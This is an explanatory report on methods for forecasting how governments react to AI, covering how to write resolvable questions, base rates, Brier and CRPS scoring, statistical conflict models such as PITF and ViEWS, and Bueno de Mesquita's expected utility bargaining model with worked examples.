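# Expert Judgment and Formal Models in Forecasting How Governments React to AI

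## Government reactions to AI as forecasting questions

Political forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on what states, legislatures and leaders will do. Analysts in ministries, companies and research institutes have recently begun applying it to artificial intelligence, estimating how likely a government is to restrict, seize, fund or attack an AI project. These estimates affect plans, since a company that sees a 5% chance of a licensing rule before its next product launch will prepare differently from one that sees a 50% chance. Analysts can base their estimates on human judgment, calculation or a mixture of the two.

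"Restrict", "seize", "fund" and "attack" are poor categories for forecasting how governments react to AI, because a government can do most of them in several ways, and the way it acts matters more to a forecaster than the category. It can take over a company, for example, by statute, by emergency order or by slow steps over a decade.

### Five kinds of reaction

The routes differ in how many people must agree, how many comparable past cases exist, and how long the forecaster must wait for an answer.

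Passing a law by a set date takes the most agreement. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. There are many past cases. The *US Congress Legislature* page of LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress and 275 completed, or 1.4%.

Executive orders are common because they need only the president's signature, though few of them concern AI. By 22 December 2025, President Trump had signed 224 executive orders since returning to office, while the sitting Congress had passed 38 bills, according to Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025). A president can also reverse course faster than a legislature. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*,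 reported one such reversal, a June 2026 order that asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Executive action can be hard to observe, too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the administration's AI framework in October as a de facto licensing system, though the administration had still not published it.

Forecasting the content of a law or treaty under negotiation is a different problem. The question might be whether safety tests will be voluntary or compulsory, and which companies must run them. A handful to a few dozen parties matter, each with a preferred outcome and some power to block the others. Their positions are a better guide to the result than a count of past negotiations, which helps little because each negotiation had its own issues and its own scale.

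A leader and a small circle usually decide whether to take military or covert action against a rival's project, and they have strong reasons to hide their intentions. The closest long record is of action against nuclear programs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that nuclear facilities or materials were targeted in states without nuclear weapons. The count dates from around 2012 and excludes anything later. The record for AI has barely begun. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) described what appear to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

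The last kind of question concerns a long-run change in the state's role, such as a government building advanced AI itself. The outcome depends on many decisions by successive governments, legislatures and companies, and only a few past projects look similar. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney put this question to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and gave them data on earlier innovations to reason from. The main difficulty is the long wait for an answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* notes that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and the answers may then be too late to use.

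| Reaction | Who decides | Comparable past cases | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law by a date | Hundreds of legislators and a president | Thousands of bills, far fewer on new technologies | Months to two years |
| Executive order | One leader and advisers | Hundreds of orders, few on AI | Days to months |
| Bargaining over content | A few to a few dozen parties | Many negotiations, each on its own scale | Months to years |
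| Military or covert action | One leader and a small circle | A dozen or so nuclear cases, hardly any for AI | Unpredictable |
| Long-run change | Successive governments and companies | A few large state projects | Years to decades |

### The methods in brief

Most forecasts of government behavior are unaided judgment, in which someone who knows the subject predicts what will happen without following a prescribed procedure. Structured expert judgment may draw on the same person, but the organizers fix the questions in advance, collect private numerical estimates and combine them by a stated rule. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used one such procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

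Forecasting tournaments score many people on the same questions, so organizers can identify accurate forecasters and give their forecasts more weight. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier tournaments. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In a simulated interaction, role-players act as the parties to a conflict, and their decision becomes the forecast.

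A formal model turns stated inputs into a forecast by calculation. Statistical models look for patterns across many past cases, for instance between a country's wealth and its risk of civil war, and extend them forward. Game-theoretic models work out how parties with given aims and given power will act on one another. They do not remove judgment from the process. In the best-known model of political bargaining, as CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) explains, experts first name the actors, define their preferences and set the range of possible outcomes, and only then does the calculation start. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.)

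Many governments favor scenario planning, in which planners imagine a range of futures without saying how likely each one is. It therefore produces no forecasts that can be scored.

### Turning a worry into a question

"Will Washington clamp down on AI?" is a reasonable worry, but the question is too vague to forecast usefully. Two people could give a clampdown the same probability, watch the same events and still disagree about whether it had happened. Vague answers are also a problem. CNAS gives the example of a United Nations warning in February 2017 that famine was likely in Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen. An aid agency could not use that warning to decide how to divide its supplies among the three countries, but it could if it knew the chances were 60%, 85% and 90%.

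A scorable question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for a yes or a no, which specify an actor, an act, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*. The actors were both chambers of Congress and the president, and the deadline was 1 January 2026. Most of the text defined the act. A qualifying law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general rules for technology. Executive orders, research funding and laws that merely defined AI did not count. The organizers reserved the right to decide cases the criteria did not cover.

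The question needs these exclusions, even though they can look pedantic. When RAND's forecasters wrote it, Congress had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate AI-generated images of people without their consent. If the organizers had loosely counted the act as an AI law, the answer would already have been yes. They classed it as a rule about published content instead.

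A single word in a forecasting question can determine whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey question on whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. A US directive of June 2026 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

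Questions about attacks also have to deal with motive. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* page has a copy of the criteria for a question about aggression between states over AI before 2030. The question uses a United Nations resolution's definition of aggression and requires the attacker to link the act explicitly to the target state's real or supposed advances in AI. The Iranian strikes would probably not meet these criteria. Fortune quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. That motive concerns war support and includes no mention of advances in AI. Someone concerned mainly with the physical safety of data centers would need a different question.

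The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran some of the largest forecasting tournaments, proposed testing a question by asking whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event occurred. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, lists "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" among the questions that fail, since countries now rarely declare war and often call their wars something else. When no single wording will do, Metaculus advises writing several narrow questions around the theme. For a state takeover of AI, forecasters could be scored on whether a government buys a majority stake in a leading company, issues an emergency order to hand over a model, or budgets for a government-run training project, though no one of these captures the whole concern.

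The source chosen to settle a question can also fail. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that ambiguity grows with the time horizon, because the world has longer to change in ways that break the question. For example, a newspaper named as the source may close. Question writers guard against this by naming a fallback source. Problems can arise even within a few months. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 of their machine-written questions. Three could not be settled for lack of data, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8% are annulled.

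Put together, the worry about Washington might become this:

> Before 1 January 2028, will the US Department of Commerce issue a legally binding order that prevents a US company from releasing a new AI model to the public? The question resolves based on the Federal Register or, if that is inconclusive, on a public statement by the department or the company.

When the answer to a question depends heavily on something else, question writers can add a condition, such as "if an AI-assisted cyberattack causes more than $1 billion of damage before 1 July 2027". If no such attack happens by then, the organizers cancel the question and don't score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute used such conditions to ask its panel about slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion if progress was slow and $70 billion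 if it was rapid.

An analyst can also combine conditional forecasts into an overall probability. Suppose the cyberattack has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of an order is 70% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of an order is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. The attack itself explains only part of the gap between 70% and 10%, because a world in which it happens probably also has more capable models and more anxious officials.

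### Base rates and the no-change forecast

After writing the question, forecasters usually start by finding a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by fp21, a think tank that studies how the US makes foreign policy, calls this a core precept of good technique. Forecasters then adjust the base rate up or down for whatever is special about the current case.

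The hard part of applying that definition is deciding which past cases are comparable. The cases chosen make up the reference class, and different classes give very different numbers. For example, Congress completed 1.4% of measures in 2023–2024. That rate is a fair starting point for one bill picked at random, but a bad one for the chance that Congress will pass any AI law at all, because members introduce many AI bills. If 100 such bills each had an independent 1.4% chance, the probability that at least one passed would be about 76%. But the bills are not independent, because the same leaders and the same president can block all of them, and most would not meet strict criteria like RAND's. A better class might be past Congresses that faced a new and contested technology, counted by whether they passed a binding law on it. That class is small, and someone has to build it by hand.

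The same choice arises with attacks on nuclear facilities. A dozen attacks in about 70 years is roughly one every six years. But many took place during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant. Fuhrmann finds only a handful of bombings outside ongoing wars between states, including Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The smaller number is the relevant one for a question about peacetime.

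Turning an attack count into a base rate requires a denominator. Fuhrmann supplies part of one by listing cases in which leaders seriously considered a strike but held back: the United States over China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and India over Pakistan's Kahuta plant in the 1980s, where Indira Gandhi approved a plan and then called it off. Fuhrmann also identifies what made attacks more likely. The attacker and the target usually had a history of violent conflict, and every non-nuclear state attacked was undemocratic. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would set the whole program back. An analyst can cautiously use such conditions to adjust the base rate for AI. For example, a country that trains its models at many sites lacks the single weak point that Syria had in 2007.

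Every forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison. The no-change forecast predicts that things will stay as they are: no law passes, no strike occurs, and next year's budget equals this year's. It takes no expertise and is often right, since governments leave most things alone in most months. On RAND's question about an AI law, the crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no law passed. That was a good forecast, but assuming no change would have done as well.

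### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the most common measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst gives a 0.25 chance that a government will restrict a certain model this year. If the government restricts it, the analyst's score is (0.25 − 1)², or 0.5625. If not, the score is (0.25 − 0)², or 0.0625. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster who is certain and wrong scores 1, the worst possible score.

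Some studies use a version that runs from 0 to 2. It adds the squared errors for both answers, yes and no, so scores on a two-way question are exactly doubled, to 1.125 and 0.125 in the example above. A score of 0.3 is mediocre on that scale but worse than always guessing 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, so comparing two studies requires knowing which version each uses.

Scoring forecasts by squared error encourages forecasters to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so shading a forecast away from q, toward either caution or drama, makes the expected score worse.

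The second part also explains why a score means little by itself, since easy questions produce low scores for everyone. Bosse and colleagues had AI systems forecast 1,499 questions, more than a third of them on regulation and government policy, and 29% resolved yes. On that set, forecasting no change with full certainty, by answering "no" to every question, would score about 0.29. Giving every question a 29% chance would score about 0.21. The best system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134, so its forecasts clearly contained some information about which events would happen.

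Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely should happen. Calibration is useful but limited, because a forecaster who said 29% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated on those 1,499 questions but would not help a policymaker tell which events were more likely.

Nobody can judge calibration from one event. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 20%. If it does happen, many people will think the forecast was foolish, but events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Bosse and colleagues write that we see only one draw from the distribution, and that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor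 60% one takes many questions. If events that a forecaster rates at 60% happen 70% of the time, it takes about 84 independent questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

A single outcome still gives a little evidence about whose forecasts to trust. If one analyst had given a government takeover a 20% chance and another 5%, and the takeover happened, readers should trust the first analyst somewhat more, because that analyst had considered it four times as probable. Such evidence can accumulate over a few years of regular forecasting about laws and executive orders. It will stay scarce for a long time for state-run AI programs and attacks on AI projects, so anyone forecasting those has to rely on how well a method has worked elsewhere.

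## Statistical models of war and political crisis

Researchers have published statistical forecasts of civil war and state collapse for long enough that others can check them. ViEWS, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) helps run, forecasts political violence month by month. PRIO (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use ViEWS for internal planning, though because of political sensitivities the institute rarely learns how.

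### How a conflict model is built

Modelers first choose the unit they will forecast, such as a country in a given year or month or, for finer detail, a map square about 55 kilometers across in a given month. They then define an outcome, either a yes-or-no event, such as the start of a civil war, or a number of deaths. Many take their death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that relies mostly on news reports.

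Next they choose predictors, such as a country's income, its type of government and recent deaths nearby. During training, a computer searches past cases for the weights that best link the predictors to the outcome. A standard method for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which uses this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the event, each x is a predictor and each b is its weight. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the odds by e^b. A weight of 3.61, for example, multiplies them by about 37. Many newer systems instead use decision trees or neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

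Finally, modelers test the result on cases they left out of training, because a model with enough weights can fit the past perfectly and still forecast badly. They must train only on data that would have been available when the forecast was made. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, forecast the whole of 2018 from data ending in October 2017. To forecast 14 months ahead, they could train only on predictors up to August 2016, because the outcomes 14 months after any later month fell outside the data.

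### The Political Instability Task Force model

The CIA funds the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that studies civil wars, collapses of government and mass killings. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a single model meant to forecast all of these two years ahead.

"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years, so the study used a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases. For each of the 117 onsets with usable data, it randomly selected three stable countries from the same region and compared all four using data from two years before the onset. If an African country fell into crisis in 1969, for example, the study compared its 1967 data with those of three African countries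 that stayed stable from 1965 to 1971.

The final model has four predictors: type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Type of government mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders compete in elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The odds of instability in such a country were about 37 times those in a full autocracy, with a margin of error from about 14 to 101. Adding income, inequality, ethnic diversity or oil exports did not improve the model, and neural networks did not do substantially better.

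The model produces a risk score, so the researchers had to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a warning. They set it to make the error rates for crisis onsets and stable cases as equal as possible. With that threshold, the model correctly classified 80% of crisis onsets and 82% of stable cases. An earlier model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, which used predictors such as income, population and mountainous terrain, correctly classified about 71% of each.

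Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst could have forecast with the model from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they re-estimated the weights from earlier data, ranked all eligible countries by risk and flagged the top fifth.

| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Instability followed | Stability followed |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 |
| Lower four-fifths | 3 | 992 |

The model placed 18 of the 21 onsets in the top fifth. The researchers had chosen the four predictors using data that ran to 2003, so the test was not completely blind. Still, three of the four onsets they later added to the data also fell in the top fifth.

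The no-change forecast, which predicts stability everywhere, would have been right in 1,225 of the 1,246 country-years, or 98%, compared with 81% for the model, but it would have missed every crisis. The percentage of correct forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how well a method predicts rare events.

### Why most alarms are false

Of the 251 alarms in that test, 18 came true, or about 7%. A model can classify most wars and most non-wars correctly and still produce mostly false alarms, because non-wars are far more common.

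Suppose wars begin in 1% of country-years, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the country-years in which a war begins and 80% of those in which none does. In 10,000 country-years, 100 wars will begin, and the model will raise an alarm for 80 of them. It will also raise false alarms for 1,980 of the other 9,900 country-years. Of its 2,060 alarms, 80 will be correct, or about 4%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

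odds after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate) = 1/99 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/99

An alarm multiplies the odds of war by four, but war remains unlikely because the initial odds are so low. Without an alarm, the chance of war falls to about 0.25%. To make half the alarms correct without changing the hit rate, the modelers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 0.8%.

This matters when modelers report their results to officials. A United States Institute of Peace (USIP) report describes certain models as having "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent" in identifying political crises early. A reader could easily misread this as meaning that a flagged country has an 80% chance of crisis.

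Another popular measure, the AUC (area under the curve), has the same weakness because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen conflict case a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which forecasts violence from past patterns alone, reports an AUC of 0.93 over 36 months but an average precision of 0.27. Average precision is the share of alarms that come true, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. Guessing would score far lower on events this rare, so the model is informative, but anyone acting on its alarms should expect many to be false.

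### How long accuracy lasts

A model is fitted to the years it was trained on and can become less accurate as the world changes. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the task force model on different periods. Its accuracy varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

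Bowlsby and colleagues found that the wave of Arab uprisings that began around 2011 did not fully explain the decline. The uprisings were a plausible cause because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as comparatively safe. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If so, re-estimating the weights on recent data helps only partly, because new patterns take years to produce enough cases to learn from.

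Another group published forecasts for every country up to 2050, which allowed a harder test. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* used data on poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and each country's history of conflict, along with outside projections of the slower-moving factors. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) compared the first nine years of forecasts with what happened and judged them "meaningful and reasonably accurate". The forecasts were more accurate for major wars than for low-level conflicts, and they missed some regional shifts.

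The detailed rates are less favorable than that verdict. The table compares the 2010–2018 results in *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) with the rates from earlier testing reported in PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*.

| Probability that counts as an alarm | Wars caught in testing | False-alarm rate in testing | Wars caught, 2010–2018 | False-alarm rate, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
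| Over 50% | 63% | 3.0% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Over 30% | 79% | 8.5% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

The comparison is rough, because the earlier tests looked only seven to nine years ahead, while the later check also included shorter forecasts, from the first year through the ninth. Shorter forecasts should be easier, so the drop in wars caught is disappointing. But false alarms also fell, which suggests that many of the probabilities were too low rather than that the model had lost its ability to rank countries. Low probabilities also fit the model's forecast that the share of countries with internal conflict would keep falling.

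The model correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011, which followed political upheavals that it did not directly take into account. Nygård and colleagues say the model often predicted that a country would have a war but not when it would start. That may be enough for a ministry deciding where to spend money on conflict prevention over a decade, but it is less useful for deciding whether to evacuate an embassy this month.

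### ViEWS and its competitions

ViEWS combines the forecasts of several models to predict conflict up to three years ahead, and it updates its forecasts every month. Its public record began in 2018, and Hegre et al. (2020) found that its forecasts from July 2018 to December 2019 held up well against earlier tests on 2015–2017. Their next set of forecasts predicted near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was sensible but much the same as a forecast of no change.

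The ViEWS team made this problem harder to avoid by running a competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths, with a live test from October 2020 to March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) notes that most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of zero change everywhere. However, PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* found that pooling the entries produced a better forecast than the average entry.

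For the next contest, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. They had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths, because an expected number alone may not show the risk of a catastrophe. A forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths and a 40% chance of none, or a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. An aid agency should prepare very differently for these two situations.

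The organizers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. It takes the forecast probabilities of at most zero deaths, at most one and so on, and adds up their squared errors. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while forecast B gives a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101, or about 1, and B scores 0.5² × 120, or 30. If 101 people die, A scores about 82 and B still scores 30. B therefore has the better average over one month with no deaths and one with 101, but A has the better average if only one month in ten has 101 deaths and the rest have none.

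Hegre and colleagues also supplied simple benchmarks. One predicts zero deaths everywhere, and its average CRPS was 56.84 for country-months from 2018 to 2023. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error, so that figure is the average number of deaths per country-month. A stronger benchmark, which also requires no theory of war, treats a country's death counts from the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes for the coming month.

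These benchmarks are hard to beat by much. The entry by Mittermaier and colleagues consistently beat a set of them up to a year ahead, but by small margins. Violence occurred in fewer than 0.4% of the monthly map squares they trained on, so almost any method gets nearly every square right. The researchers concluded from a simulation that the small margins probably reflect sizable improvements in places with violence. When they ranked methods at the country level, the benchmarks did better in peaceful countries and the models did clearly better in countries with fighting.

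*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) presents a model that finds past episodes whose spread across the map resembles the latest fighting, then bases its forecast on what followed them. The paper reports better accuracy than the ViEWS ensemble. In one example, on the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, ViEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, while the new model did so in 8. The actual number of squares with more than seven deaths was 7.

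In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network on past conflict deaths alone and reports state-of-the-art results on three held-out years. *The Currents of Conflict*, which also uses only past patterns, beat the best ViEWS ensemble in the first three months of its forecasts and did marginally worse on average over 36 months. Surprisingly, methods with no data on poverty or government can compete with ViEWS, which uses both.

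### Why new wars are harder to forecast

Recent violence is the strongest predictor of future violence, according to von der Maase. Fighting weakens the economy and the state, leaves weapons and grievances behind, and can spread to neighboring areas. A death count also reflects things that nobody measures well, such as the breakdown of a local ceasefire. Forecasters don't have this signal before a first outbreak. The remaining predictors, like income and terrain, barely change from year to year, so they can help identify a country at risk but can't explain why war would start this year rather than in five years.

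A model's overall score can conceal this weakness. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, 20 are at war. Over the next year, 18 of the wars continue, two end and one new war begins. A forecast of no change is right about 97 countries and identifies 18 of the 19 at war, but it misses the new war, which is the event an early-warning system most needs to predict. A model could match that record without containing any information about how wars start, so modelers should report results for new wars separately.

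Training a model to minimize its average error can make the problem worse. Huang and Hampton (2025) explain in *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer* that such a model tends to smooth over sudden bursts of events and so forecasts too few when they come. They worked with weekly counts of political events in 97 provinces of five Middle Eastern countries, and 93% of the counts were zero. Their model, which won a US government-backed contest in 2023, corrects for bursts only when the latest count is unusually high or well above the forecast, so the correction helps mainly after a burst has begun.

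Most AI policy questions resemble new wars more than continuing ones. A first licensing rule, a first seizure of a company or a first attack on a training site would have no recent history of its own to extrapolate from. A government's second and third rules would probably be easier to forecast than its first.

### Could a similar model forecast AI policy?

The conflict models depend on many similar cases, stable links between predictors and outcomes, and predictors measured in advance. The question of whether a law will pass by a set date comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Congress handles thousands of bills, the steps are fixed, and the sponsors, committee votes and party majorities are on record. A modeler could train a model on past bills and use it to estimate the probability that each new AI bill will pass. The links between predictors and outcomes would be less stable,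 since a change of majority can alter which bills advance. The model would help less in forecasting whether Congress will pass any binding AI law at all, because that question has so few comparable cases.

Presidents sign enough executive orders to model how often they appear. If a president signed AI orders at a steady rate of one every three months, the chance of at least one in the next month would be 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. But that probability doesn't indicate whether the order would tighten or loosen the rules. The useful predictors of an order's content are often private, and their relationship to the content may change with each new president or within one presidency, as it did in the reversal of June 2026.

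These models are poorly suited to predicting what a law or treaty will contain after bargaining. Past negotiations differ too much from one another to pool as training cases, and analysts usually have to ask experts in each case about the natural predictors, which are the parties' aims and power.

Attacks on AI projects are too rare to model statistically. Goldstone and colleagues had 117 onsets of political instability for their four predictors, but the nuclear record contains only a dozen or so attacks, too few to estimate separate weights for regime type, rivalry and the number of sites. Some covert attacks may never enter any dataset. Data on wars between states don't solve the problem, because those wars are also rare and cases like Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine differ from a raid on a laboratory or data center.

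Long-run changes in the state's role have few precedents, and the links between predictors and outcomes are likely to change over time. The conflict forecasts to 2050 could rely on published projections of population and education, but a similar forecast for AI would need a projection of AI capabilities over several decades, which is at least as uncertain as the political question itself.

Modelers can reply that a forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Experts also have a poor record of predicting major political events, as USIP points out, and policymakers relied on them for most of the period after the Second World War. Even a weak model provides a consistent starting probability, because it applies the same rule to every country regardless of headlines. In the task force's test, instability followed in about 7% of the flagged country-years and 0.3% of the rest. An analyst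 who reads alarming news about a flagged country can start from 7% and adjust for the news.

Low probabilities of war can also justify action. Suppose a war would cost 100 times as much as a precaution that prevents it one time in four. At a 4% chance of war, the precaution's expected saving (0.04 × 0.25 × 100 = 1) equals its cost. If the risk were slightly higher or the precaution slightly cheaper, it would be worthwhile, even though most of the alarms would be false.

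The reply is persuasive for countries and events like those in the training data, but weaker for unusual cases. For example, Nygård and colleagues' model put the risk of civil war in the United States at around 10% in each year from 2010. An analyst should check how similar the cases behind that estimate are to the United States before using it as a starting point.

The same habit can help with AI policy even when nobody can train a forecasting model. Suppose an analyst estimates from past uses of emergency powers that there is a 2% chance a government will order a company to hand over an AI model this year. Officials then begin drafting an order, and the analyst judges that such drafting is four times as likely in years that end with an order as in years that don't. The odds rise from 2/98 to 8/98, a probability of about 7.5%. The multiplier is a guess, but a colleague who thinks it should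 be ten can redo the calculation and get 17%.

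## Game-theoretic models of political bargaining

Forecasters can use game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each party's best move depends on what the others do, to predict what a law or treaty will contain. The best-known model of this kind comes from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University who has used it for the CIA, the Pentagon and large companies. Political scientists call it the expected utility model, after the average of how much an actor values each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

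### From expert ratings to a first forecast

The analyst starts by placing the possible outcomes of a dispute on a numerical scale. In a hypothetical dispute over how strict a rule on AI releases will be, 0 might mean no rule and 100 a ban on releasing any advanced model without a government license. The analyst then lists every actor with enough influence to affect the result, and experts rate each actor's position, power and salience, as Bueno de Mesquita explains in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011). Position is the outcome the actor is arguing for now, which may differ from what it privately wants. Power is how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is the priority it gives the issue.

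| Actor | Position | Power | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| AI companies | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Legislature | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Safety groups | 90 | 15 | 95 |

The simplest forecast is a weighted mean of the positions:

forecast = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

The executive's weight is 100 × 60, or 6,000, and the companies' is 5,400. The legislature has more power than the companies but pays little attention, so its weight is only 2,100. The safety groups care most, but their weight is only 1,425. The weighted mean is 51 on the strictness scale, which represents a moderately strict rule, not a probability.

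The original model instead begins with the weighted median, the position that would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. To find it, the analyst lines up the actors from lenient to strict and adds their weights in that order until the sum passes half the total weight, which here is 7,462.5. The companies and the legislature together reach 7,500, so the median is the legislature's position, 50.

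| Change to the ratings | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 50 |
| Executive's salience is 61 | 51 | 70 |
| Executive's salience is 90 | 54 | 70 |
| Executive's salience and position are both 90 | 64 | 90 |
| Safety groups left off the list | 47 | 50 |

Experts cannot distinguish a salience of 60 from one of 61, yet that one-point difference moves the median by 20 points. The mean is less sensitive, but it still shifts by 13 points if the experts have misjudged both how much the executive cares and what it wants. Both formulas depend on the experts' inputs, so an analyst with poor information about the White House will get a poor forecast from either.

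### Challenges and concessions

The rest of the model simulates the bargaining. For every pair of actors, it calculates whether each would gain by challenging the other to adopt its position. Four actors require 12 of these calculations, and ten actors require 90. The value to one actor of challenging another is:

s × [P × gain − (1 − P) × loss] + (1 − s) × gain

Here s is the target's salience, written as a fraction, which serves as the model's probability that the target will resist. P is the challenger's chance of winning if the target resists. P depends on third parties, because each actor backs the side closer to its own position. The strength of an actor's backing is its power times its salience times the difference between its distances from the two sides.

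Suppose the executive challenges the AI companies, whose position is 50 points away. The executive contributes 6,000 × 50, or 300,000, to its side. The legislature is 10 points closer to the executive than to the companies, so it adds 21,000 to the executive's side, and the safety groups add another 71,250. The companies contribute 270,000 to their own side. The executive's chance of winning is therefore 392,250 ÷ 662,250, or 59.2%.

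If a win is worth 50 points and a defeat costs 50, the two sides' expected gains from a challenge are:

- executive: 0.9 × (0.592 × 50 − 0.408 × 50) + 0.1 × 50 = 13.3
- companies: 0.6 × (0.408 × 50 − 0.592 × 50) + 0.4 × 50 = 14.5

An actor challenges its rival if it expects to gain more than it would by leaving the rival alone. This example assumes that nothing would change if the rival were left alone, so the value of doing so is zero. The full model also allows for a chance that the rival will drift toward the median on its own. Both sides expect to gain, so they challenge each other, and the model predicts a clash with an uncertain result. The companies expect to gain despite being weaker because the executive's salience of 60 implies a 40% chance that it will concede without resisting.

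If the executive's salience rises to 90, its chance of winning rises to 67%. It now expects to gain 20 points by challenging the companies, and they expect to lose 10 by challenging it. Both sides can see who is stronger, so the companies offer a compromise. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reconstructed the rule for the size of the compromise from earlier publications. The weaker side moves by the distance between the two positions times the ratio of the two expected values. The companies therefore move 50 × 10 ÷ 20 = 25 points, from 20 to 45. They would give in completely if they expected to lose more than the executive expected to gain.

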